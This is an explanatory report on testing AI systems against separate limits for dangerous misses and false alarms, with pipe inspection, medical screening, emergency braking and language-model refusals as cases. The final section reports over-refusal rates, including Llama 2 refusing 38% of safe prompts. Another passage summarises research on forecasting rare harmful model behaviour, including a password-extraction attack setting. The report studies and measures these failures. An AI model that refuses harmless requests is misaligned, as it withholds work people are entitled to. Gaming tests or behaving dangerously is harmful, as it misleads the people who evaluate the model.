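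The pipe plant could use the thresholds from settings A and B together. The system orders an inspection for the 179 images that score above A's threshold and clears the 8,912 below B's. An engineer looks at the 909 in between, including 18 of dangerous pipes. Suppose the engineer correctly clears 60% of the sound pipes and wrongly clears one of the 18 dangerous ones. The table compares this arrangement with three others. In the last row, the engineer has the same error rates but checks everything that B flags.

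| Arrangement | Misses | Photographs reviewed | Site visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A, no review | 20 | 0 | 179 |
| Setting B, no review | 2 | 0 | 1,088 |
| Review of uncertain images | 3 | 909 | 552 |
| Review of all images flagged under B | about 7 | 1,088 | about 489 |

Reviewing only the uncertain images requires half as many site visits as B and misses one more dangerous pipe. It also misses fewer pipes than reviewing every flag, because the engineer can't overrule the model on the 80 dangerous pipes it flags with the most confidence. The gap in misses would probably be smaller in practice, since an engineer should dismiss fewer of the obvious cases.

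Abstention doesn't help with the two pipes that B misses, because the model classifies them as sound with high confidence. Developers often treat a case as uncertain when it lies near the model's decision boundary, the line that separates one answer from the other. Varshney explains that this is reasonable where there are many training examples, but where there are few or none, the boundary's position depends mostly on the model's built-in assumptions, so the model can be wrong about a case far from the boundary. Varshney recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features.

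The plant could do this with a rule that sends every snowy photograph to the engineer, regardless of the model's score. If 2% of photographs show snow, the rule adds at most 200 to the engineer's pile. But such a rule works only for conditions someone has thought of. The pipe inspector would also still clear about 8,912 images without a human check, so it stays in the strictest column of the AISL table.

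### What a human check catches

For the abnormality detector, the council suggests having an operator check each alarm before taking action, such as shutting down the plant. It argues that the model can then be less accurate. But as with the pipe inspector's flags, the check can catch false alarms but not misses. To catch misses, a plant still needs its conventional alarms and shutdown systems, or operators who watch the process directly.

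To catch the pipe inspector's misses, an engineer would have to review the photographs the model clears. At one minute each, B's 8,912 cleared images would take about 149 hours, and only two of them show dangerous pipes. Reviewing the 909 uncertain images would take about 15 hours, compared with about 167 for all 10,000, so the plant would lose most of the time it saved on photographs.

The engineer also might not find both pipes. Someone who has seen thousands of correct "not required" outputs may stop looking carefully because they have learned to trust a system that is nearly always right. This differs from alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a system that is often wrong.

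Evidence from medicine suggests that people can rely far too heavily on AI suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main test. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

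These percentages don't apply directly to a refinery. The radiologists had to choose among several grades, while the pipe engineer only decides whether a visit is necessary, and the suggestions the radiologists saw were wrong far more often than the pipe model's "not required" outputs are. But the results show that a person who sees the output first is not an independent check. An engineer who finds 90% of dangerous pipes when working alone may catch far fewer than 90% of those the model misses.

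The plant can make the check more independent by hiding the model's output until the engineer has recorded a judgment. This takes as long as working without the model, so it is practical only for a sample or for the most dangerous pipes. Checking 500 gas pipes this way would take a little over eight hours per round.

Human checking may also weaken over time. ENEOS is developing automatic operation partly because it has fewer experienced operators. The crude oil unit has as many as 930 sensors, and nobody could confirm every valve movement, so operators have to supervise the system and take over when necessary. If they seldom run the unit by hand, they may be out of practice when they need to take over. A plant that relies on operators for safety should give them regular practice in manual control, and should not lower the requirements for its limits and shutdown systems because an operator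 is present.

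## How can each target be shown to be met?

Suppose the plant tests setting B on 1,000 photographs chosen at random, and an engineer visits every pipe in them to establish the right answers. B flags 109 of the pipes and judges 901 correctly. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share p measured on n cases is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This puts B's accuracy between 88% and 92%, and the share of pipes it flags between 9% and 13%. In a round of 10,000 pipes, B would flag at most about 1,300 for inspection. The plant allows 1,500 inspections, so 1,000 photographs are enough to show that B meets the performance target.

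The same photographs include only about ten dangerous pipes. Finding all ten would prove little, because setting A, which misses one dangerous pipe in five, would also find all ten about 11% of the time. More photographs of sound pipes would narrow the interval for accuracy but would not improve the estimate of how often dangerous pipes are missed.

### How many dangerous pipes a claim needs

As in the Neyman-Pearson algorithm, the chance of missing none of n dangerous pipes is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true miss rate is p. With a miss rate of 10% and 29 pipes, this is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so a plant whose model misses none of 29 can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. For other rates, the number of pipes comes from:

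(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Claim about the miss rate | Dangerous pipes, none missed | Photographs, if 1% show dangerous pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 14,900 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |

Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the number of pipes is roughly 3/p, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic discussion of why seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to reading documents and also arrives at about 2,995 cases for a 0.1% limit on critical errors.

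These are minimum numbers. If the model misses one pipe, a claim of "below 2%" needs 236 dangerous pipes instead of 149, and with two misses it needs 313. Even a model with a true miss rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 149 pipes with no misses allowed. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the plant would need about 970 dangerous pipes and a rule that allows up to 12 misses.

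The formula assumes independent cases. If the 149 photographs show only 15 different pipes, and the model gives the same answer for every photograph of a pipe, the plant has only 15 independent cases, and a test with no misses shows only that the miss rate is below about 18%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives a similar warning about test documents by the same author. The formula also requires testers to fix the size of the test in advance, because a team that can stop whenever the results look good will pass too often.

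*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about a system's behaviour in use. The sample must be large enough, the test cases must represent those the system will meet, and passing must reflect a general ability rather than familiarity with the test. A plant that photographs 149 corroded pipes in one dry week meets the first condition but not the second.

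### Can a good development process fill the gap?

Few plants have 149 suitable photographs of dangerous pipes, let alone 2,995. This is a good practical reason to judge external quality from the internal qualities, as AIST does. AIST does so for a more general reason: it assumes that external quality usually can't be measured satisfactorily with a number, partly because some requirements are qualitative. It still wants numerical tests wherever possible. It also mentions methods for calculating an upper limit on a model's error rate across all inputs, but in 2023 considered them too inaccurate for practical use.

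A team can follow a sound process and still produce a bad model. The case for relying on process comes mainly from conventional software. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) credits the DO-178 standards, which have governed aircraft software development since the 1980s, with good safety results. But aviation became safer for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the standards contributed. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) applies the same principle to trained models, matching the rigour of development to the level of safety required. It acknowledges that machine-learning development is less mature and that many of the methods it would require are still being researched.

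AIST describes a plausible process measure that fails. Neuron coverage measures how much of a neural network the test inputs activate, much as older coverage measures track how much of a program the tests run. According to the research AIST cites, a model can be accurate with low neuron coverage or inaccurate with high coverage, and the measure depends more on the model's capacity than on its defects. A team could therefore reach a demanding coverage target and learn almost nothing about misses.

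Tests can also miss faults. If the inspectors who labelled the test photographs overlooked corrosion under fresh paint, the test won't penalize a model for missing it. AIST warns that tests can't detect errors that are also in the test data, and that a bug in the training program can lower a model's quality without showing up in tests. Careful labelling and code review can catch these problems, so process evidence can reveal faults that a larger test would not.

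The two kinds of evidence can be combined. Suppose a good model misses 0.5% of dangerous pipes and a bad one misses 5%. In a test on 59 dangerous pipes, 74% of good models and 5% of bad ones would miss none. If the supplier's process produces a bad model 30% of the time, a model that misses none has a 2.7% chance of being bad. If the process produces a bad model only 5% of the time, the chance is 0.3%. A better process is therefore valuable, but the calculation requires knowing how often the process produces bad models, and AIST's internal levels don't include that figure.

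Work on safety assurance mostly supports using evidence about both the development process and the resulting system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) asks for test results on the model and assurance of how developers managed the data and training. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats process assessments as evidence that the process is reliable, and measurements of dangerous failures as evidence that the output is reliable. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that assurance will require statistical arguments about the failures that remain.

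A plant can complete the required process and still have no evidence about misses. For example, the developers of the Liaison Council's abnormality detector could finish the work for internal level 1 without any real abnormalities to test it on. The plant should ask separately for tests on real abnormalities, even if there are only a few.

### Getting more from few dangerous cases

The easiest improvement is to stop choosing photographs at random. The plant can take 149 dangerous pipes from its maintenance records instead of labelling 14,900 photographs to find them. This assumes that the pipes in the records resemble those the model will be used on. The recorded pipes may be too easy a test, because somebody has already noticed their corrosion.

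The plant can also test each dangerous situation separately. Suppose the model misses 10 of 100 dangerous pipes under snow and 1 of 100 without snow. If 10% of the dangerous pipes are under snow, the overall miss rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.9%. In a winter when half of them are under snow, it is 5.5%. The plant can recalculate the overall rate without new tests if it knows what share of dangerous pipes is under snow and the cases within each group are typical. But to show that the miss rate is below 2% in each of five situations, it needs at least 149 cases of each, or 745 in total.

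**Simulation** can supply conditions that the plant has rarely photographed. Developers could add snow to existing photographs or render corroded pipes on a computer. The results are useful only if the model makes the same mistakes on artificial images as on real ones. The plant can check this for conditions where it has both kinds of image. Abrecht and colleagues recommend collecting real data under varied conditions, because real scenes contain details that nobody thought to specify.

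A related technique, metamorphic testing, checks whether the model's answers stay consistent when they should. If the model flags a corroded pipe but clears it when developers darken the photograph slightly, one of the two answers is wrong. The test needs no label, as long as the alteration doesn't change the right answer. But ten altered copies of a photograph aren't independent cases, so they can't replace new cases in the formula.

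**Importance sampling** produces rare conditions more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimated rate to account for this. For example, a simulated furnace controller might be dangerous mainly when a particular sensor fails, which happens in one run in 1,000. Developers make the sensor fail in half of 10,000 runs and see 100 dangerous outcomes. They count each as 0.002 of an outcome (0.001/0.5), so the estimated rate is 0.2 in 10,000 runs, or one in 50,000. With ordinary sampling, 10,000 runs would probably have produced no dangerous outcomes.

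The estimate depends on knowing how often the sensor fails and on the developers having thought of the important causes of failure. If the sensor's true failure rate is one in 100, the estimate is ten times too low. Another method, multilevel splitting, repeatedly restarts the simulation from the runs that came closest to failure. If one run in ten reaches the first of three stages, and one in ten of the runs restarted from each stage reaches the next, the chance of reaching the last is one in 1,000. This method assumes that runs closer to failure on the chosen measure are more likely to fail.

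Kaur's analysis supports testing on deliberately difficult cases. If an unsafe model fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time, a single pass is nine times as likely from the safe model. With random testing, it would take about 4,400 cases to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the safe model fails the difficult test 85% of the time, a pass is only 1.5 times as likely from the safe model. The method therefore requires some knowledge of how both kinds of model behave on the test, and it doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use.

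If a system has protection outside the model, it can be easier to test the protection. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, compares the harm that follows a failure with the control switched on and with it switched off. For the furnace, engineers can feed 299 varied dangerous temperature recommendations to the external safety mechanism instead of waiting for the model to produce them. If the mechanism stops all 299, that supports the claim that its failure rate is below 1%. The test recommendations must resemble real ones, including any that arrive when the computer is overloaded or a sensor is faulty.

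### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test can also record how close the model came to failing on each case. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such scores to forecast failures that never occurred in the test. They assume that, among the highest scores, the share S of cases above a score s follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(s) ≈ a × s + b

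Suppose the pipe model misses a pipe when its score exceeds 6. In a test of a few hundred dangerous pipes, one in 10 scores above 2, one in 100 scores above 4, and none reaches 6. The share falls to a tenth with every two points. If that trend continues, one dangerous pipe in 1,000 would score above 6, so the miss rate can be estimated at 0.1% without testing 2,995 dangerous pipes.

Jones and colleagues report good forecasts of how often language models would show behaviours that were absent from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries. When they assumed a log-normal tail instead, the forecast frequencies were far too low. The method also needs test cases that represent the most dangerous kinds of input. If none of the test pipes is under snow, the line applies only to pipes without snow.

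Schwarzer and Niekum showed in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (May 2026) that this weakness matters in practice. They gave toxic prompts from real users to 11 language models and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, and by a factor of about 60 in one set of prompts that they chose to illustrate a large error.

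Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the forecast works. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks at random into a small test set and a much larger set that represents future use. They fit the line to the highest scores in the small set, compare its forecast with the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the squared difference. An extra term in the training loss preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

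A model could become more predictable by becoming consistently dangerous. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a harmful response rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore discards any training signal that would raise a task's risk score.

The method was tested in two artificial settings. In one, a language model has to keep a password secret, and a few prompts are unusually effective attacks. In the other, an agent moves through a grid to a goal, and a few layouts are full of traps. The small set usually contained none of these rare prompts or layouts.

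| | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the small and large sets | 44 and 891 | 96 and 1,920 |
| Share of rare dangerous tasks | 0.32% | About 0.15% |
| Forecast error after the new training | About 1/60 | 1/14 |
| Forecast error after training directly for lower risk or higher return | More than 1/6 | 1/15 |
| New training plus a correction to the forecast | About 1/75 | 1/52 |
| Direct training plus the same correction | More than 1/6 | 1/26 |

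The errors are squared and measured relative to the original model's. In the password game, the new training lowered the highest risk about as much as direct training did. In the grid, it raised the average return by 27% and cut the worst loss by more than two-thirds.

The results on real toxic prompts were more modest. In the first training runs, the models stopped giving normal replies. A gentler version of the method avoided this, cut the squared error to about a third, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not seen in training.

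This is promising, but it doesn't yet solve a plant's shortage of dangerous cases, because the training requires large sets with enough rare cases to check the forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful when a team needs many forecasts from small sets, as a supplier with similar systems at hundreds of sites might. They trained models with at most 8 billion parameters and tested them only on new tasks similar to those in training. The models also forecast how bad the worst case will be, whereas the pipe plant needs to know how often misses occur.

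### Monitoring each target separately

A successful test can go out of date. Suppose a contractor applies a new coating that hides corrosion from the camera, and setting B's misses rise from 2 to 20 per round. Its accuracy falls only from 90.08% to 89.90%. Nobody would notice this drop, because false alarms normally vary by about 30 from one round to the next. The number of inspections also falls by 18, which looks like a slight improvement.

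AIST lists four things to monitor: accuracy, business measures such as the number of inspections, the model's outputs and its inputs. The first two are easy to monitor for the pipe plant's performance target, because engineers can count the false alarms among the roughly 1,088 results from each round of visits.

To monitor misses by checking cleared pipes at random, the plant would have to visit about 1,240 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 missed pipes. A better way is to photograph corroded pipes that engineers have found independently of the model, for instance on patrol or by measuring wall thickness. If the miss rate has risen to 20%, photographing 14 such pipes gives a 96% chance of finding at least one miss. Even at B's normal miss rate of 2%, about a quarter of these checks would find one or more misses, so a single miss should prompt a larger test rather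 than an immediate shutdown.

Input monitoring can give an earlier warning because it doesn't need the right answers. Software can compare new photographs with the training data, or track changes in the model's confidence. But these checks may flag a large, harmless change in the weather and miss a new coating on a few pipes because it hardly alters the overall statistics. So the plant should also record known changes, such as new coatings, cameras and inspection routes.

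### Accepting a retrained model

AIST warns that an updated model may make mistakes on inputs that the old one judged correctly. At internal level 2, developers must repeat the original tests before each update. At level 3, they must also test on data from operation and on regularly updated test sets. Systems that update themselves during use need a built-in check at level 3 that can suspend an update. Automatic updating would be a poor choice for the pipe inspector, since its misses are seldom discovered quickly enough for such a check.

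The next example compares the current pipe model with a retrained one. The plant allows a miss rate of at most 5% and tests both models on the same 149 dangerous pipes.

| | Current model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per round | 990 | 700 |
| Accuracy | About 90% | About 93% |
| Misses among 149 dangerous pipes | 2 | 5 |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence | About 4% | About 7% |

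A rule based on accuracy would accept the retrained model. A rule that rejects an update only when misses have risen by a statistically significant amount would also accept it, because the difference between 2 and 5 misses could easily be chance. With so few dangerous cases, the second rule would accept many models that are worse.

For risk avoidance, the retrained model should have to show that it meets the ceiling, as the first model did, and it fails to do so. For performance, the plant can compare averages and allow a small agreed loss, because it has plenty of data and a single error matters little. It should also examine any dangerous pipe that the old model found and the new one misses, even if the totals are equal.

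Repeated attempts weaken the test. A model with a miss rate exactly at the ceiling has up to a 5% chance of passing, so if a supplier submits 20 different models like this, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. Developers may also tune their models to the familiar 149 pipes. The plant should therefore withhold some dangerous pipes from the developers and add new ones over time. It also has to keep the old photographs, so its contract with the supplier should settle who stores them and who may use them for testing.

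## How are the two targets set in medicine, road vehicles and language models?

The pipe plant chose its own limits on misses and inspections. A company that sells a diagnostic system or a car in the United States also has to satisfy a regulator, while developers of language models mostly set and check their own targets.

### Diagnosing diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness without treatment. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, it affects a third of people with diabetes, and systematic screening prevents 95% of the vision loss. But there are too few eye specialists, some doctors don't refer their patients, and some patients don't attend screening.

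In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a medical diagnosis without a doctor reviewing the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the system decides whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. The severe error is to clear someone who has the disease, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist.

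*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the test behind the authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. Experts at a reading centre established the right answers from more detailed photographs and scans of the same eyes. The trial had a separate target for each kind of error, fixed in advance:

| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
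|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Sensitivity is the medical name for recall. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system correctly clears, or one minus the false-positive rate. The system had to meet both targets, so it would have failed with 99% sensitivity and 80% specificity, or with the figures reversed. The pipe plant likewise limited both misses and inspections.

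The trial also had a target for the share of patients whose images the system could use, and the actual share was 96.1%. Without this measure, a developer could improve both other results by having the system reject every difficult photograph.

The evidence is weaker for sensitivity than for specificity. The whole interval for specificity is above its target, but the interval for sensitivity begins at 81.8%, below the required 85%. The observed sensitivity met the target, but the true sensitivity could be below it. Only 198 participants had the disease. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, showing with the same confidence that it exceeds 85% would require about 890 people with the disease, or about 3,700 participants at this trial's rate of disease.

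The target permits almost 15% of cases to be missed, compared with 5% at the plant. Whether that is reasonable depends on what would happen without the system. Suppose only half of a clinic's patients would ever see a specialist, and the specialist never misses a case. Half of the people with retinopathy would get a diagnosis, compared with 87% if the clinic used the system on everyone. But if only 60% of the people it flags go to a specialist, the share who reach treatment falls to 52%, and most of the advantage disappears. In a clinic where every patient already gets an expert examination, using the system instead would cause more cases to be missed.

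The manufacturer sets such targets with some outside input. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study of a later version, which works with a cheaper handheld camera. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, funded the study, and the FDA advised on the endpoints and statistical tests. The researchers registered their plan publicly on 29 March, 26 days after they began enrolling patients. Registering it before enrolling anyone would have protected better against a change of target.

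The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the system's diagnoses and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it. That figure shows that IDx-DR is commercially available on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how many patients kept their sight because of the system. The FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three further trials of another system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

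### Sharing out the reading of mammograms

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so researchers could compare AI with an established practice rather than with a fixed number. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

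AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that a commercial AI system scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram, and a second radiologist also read those that scored 10.

The severe error is a missed cancer. Because nobody knows on the day of the screening how many cancers were missed, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The performance requirements are to save radiologists' time and to avoid recalling healthy women.

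The trial had a non-inferiority design, in which researchers first choose how much worse the new method may be than the existing one, then test whether they can rule out a larger difference. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening passed this test for interval cancers. The table adds the accuracy figures from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* and the workload from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

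| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | Comparison group |

If the comparison group needed exactly two readings per mammogram, a 44% reduction means about 1.12 readings per mammogram, so roughly one in eight would have had a second reader.

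The headline that AI cut interval cancers by 12% overstates the evidence. With about 53,000 women in each group, there were about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a 35% decrease to an increase of almost 20%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial gives good evidence that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, but only weak evidence that it made them rarer.

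Sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening equally, whether or not finding it prevented any harm. The figures in the table imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman.

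The severity of the interval cancers is more relevant to risk avoidance. AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours among them and 27% fewer non-luminal A cancers, which are generally more aggressive. These figures are encouraging, but they come from even smaller numbers of women.

AI saved radiologists time with no visible increase in missed cancers or false recalls. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the researchers think the results could justify introducing AI, particularly where staff are short. The loss function of Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates assigns a numerical penalty to a miss, but neither this trial nor the retinopathy trial did so.

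### Braking for real hazards and for nothing

An automatic emergency braking system uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. People can be severely injured if it fails to brake for a car or a pedestrian. They can also be injured if it brakes unnecessarily at high speed, because the vehicle behind may not stop in time. Both errors therefore come under risk avoidance, while performance includes a smooth ride and the driver's willingness to leave the system on.

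The US rule on these systems is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted in May 2024. It makes them compulsory on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from a maker of test equipment, lists the situations that testers set up on a track:

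| Situation | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| A vehicle ahead is stopped, slower or braking | Avoid contact at speeds up to 62 mph |
| A pedestrian is crossing the road, standing in it or walking along it | Avoid contact, with tests in daylight and darkness |
| A steel plate lies flat in the lane | Avoid unnecessary hard braking |
| Two vehicles stand on either side of the car's path | Avoid unnecessary hard braking |

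The system must still brake for an imminent collision at speeds above those in the no-contact tests, up to 90 mph if the collision would be with a vehicle and up to 45 mph if it would be with a pedestrian. In the tests for false activation, automatic braking may not add 0.25 g or more (g is the acceleration due to gravity) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking.

The steel plates that road crews use to cover trenches can reflect radar strongly, even though a car can drive over them. *Test Track Procedures for Heavy-Vehicle Forward Collision Warning* sets out the same two kinds of false-alarm test for lorries, as situations in which developers typically suppress warnings. The standard needs both false-alarm tests and tests with a real vehicle or pedestrian, because a system that suppressed too much would pass the false-alarm tests but fail the others.

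However, a carmaker has to show that its system brakes in many situations, while only two tests check for braking without cause. Neither measures how often this happens on ordinary roads. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it happens less than once per million miles would take about three million miles without a single case.

The contents list of the 2024 rule on GovInfo shows that NHTSA considered two alternatives to the false-activation tests: having carmakers document their development process, and having cars store data. NHTSA kept the tests. Stored data would be a useful addition, because a record of each activation could reveal false alarms in situations nobody had thought to test.

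Two track tests can miss some of the false braking that lorry drivers complain about. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' trade publication Land Line, reports that drivers have described false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints, and the investigation remains open. Some of the lorries came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. These are different vehicles with different systems, and 18 complaints don't establish how often false braking happens, but they show that it is more than a nuisance.

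### Where the braking rule stands

The standard is final, but carmakers do not have to comply yet. In June 2024, they petitioned NHTSA to reconsider it. NHTSA made limited changes that November, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), and rejected the other requests. In January 2025, the carmakers' main trade association asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The next month, the court put the case on hold while the government reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in spring 2026.

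On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move major carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The original deadline applies until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In early tests of 2025 model-year cars, the systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

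NHTSA proposes to postpone the deadline but keep the no-contact requirement. That is better than weakening a safety limit just because current products fail to meet it, but it lets carmakers keep selling cars that would fail the tests. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. NHTSA replies that the systems are already standard on almost all new light vehicles and that a rushed rollout could put unreliable ones on the road. Its request for data suggests that it doesn't yet know how many false activations the stricter braking requirement would cause.

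### How false-alarm suppression figured in a death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, describes the software's response second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

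Uber's engineers worried that the software would detect hazards that didn't exist and carry out extreme manoeuvres, so they built in a one-second delay called action suppression. The delay applied whenever preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over, but the vehicle didn't alert them when the delay began.

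After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the vehicle sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
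| 5.2 to 2.5 | About 45 | The classification keeps changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends, the alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

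Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane, and didn't predict that she would cross. The design didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The vehicle was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. If it had braked at once within the limits Uber had set, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking would have built up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the same maximum braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The suppression therefore removed a chance to reduce the impact speed, but by then the software had already failed for more than four seconds to recognise what it had detected.

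The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator, who was distracted by her phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. It found that the lack of emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable made the tests more dangerous, but it did not list suppression in the probable cause.

Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies during the delay, even though it switched off the car's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. Delaying the response to possible false alarms might have been acceptable if another reliable system could brake in the meantime, but a person with little to do for most of the journey was a poor substitute for such a system.

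After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression in stages and then removed it. The software now braked hard even when braking could only soften an impact, and the car's original emergency braking stayed on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. However, it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, so the result doesn't show what would happen at 45 mph.

Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it and to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Better recognition therefore seems to have mattered more than the length of the delay, much as a sharper camera helped the pipe plant more than any change to the threshold.

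### Harmful answers and wrongful refusals

For a language model, the severe error is an answer that helps someone cause serious harm. The opposite error is refusing a harmless request. One such refusal usually does little damage, so developers can treat the rate of these refusals as part of average performance. But a refusal can have serious consequences, for example if someone urgently needs information about an overdose.

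Developers often publish both rates in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests at release. They need both because harmful requests are rare, so overall accuracy would hide the severe errors, as it did for the pipe plant. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that never refuses is right on 99.9% of requests.

*XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, was an early independent benchmark with both kinds of request. It has 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that refuses it because of the word "kill" makes much the same mistake as a braking system that reacts to a steel plate. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright.

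*OR-Bench*, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, tested 32 models on a much larger collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, along with 600 toxic ones. Models that rejected more of the toxic prompts generally rejected more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. The models therefore seemed to differ mostly in where they fell on a shared trade-off between rejecting toxic prompts and answering harmless ones. Newer models may have improved on that trade-off, and the correlation doesn't prove that any particular model had to reject more harmless prompts in order to reject more toxic ones.

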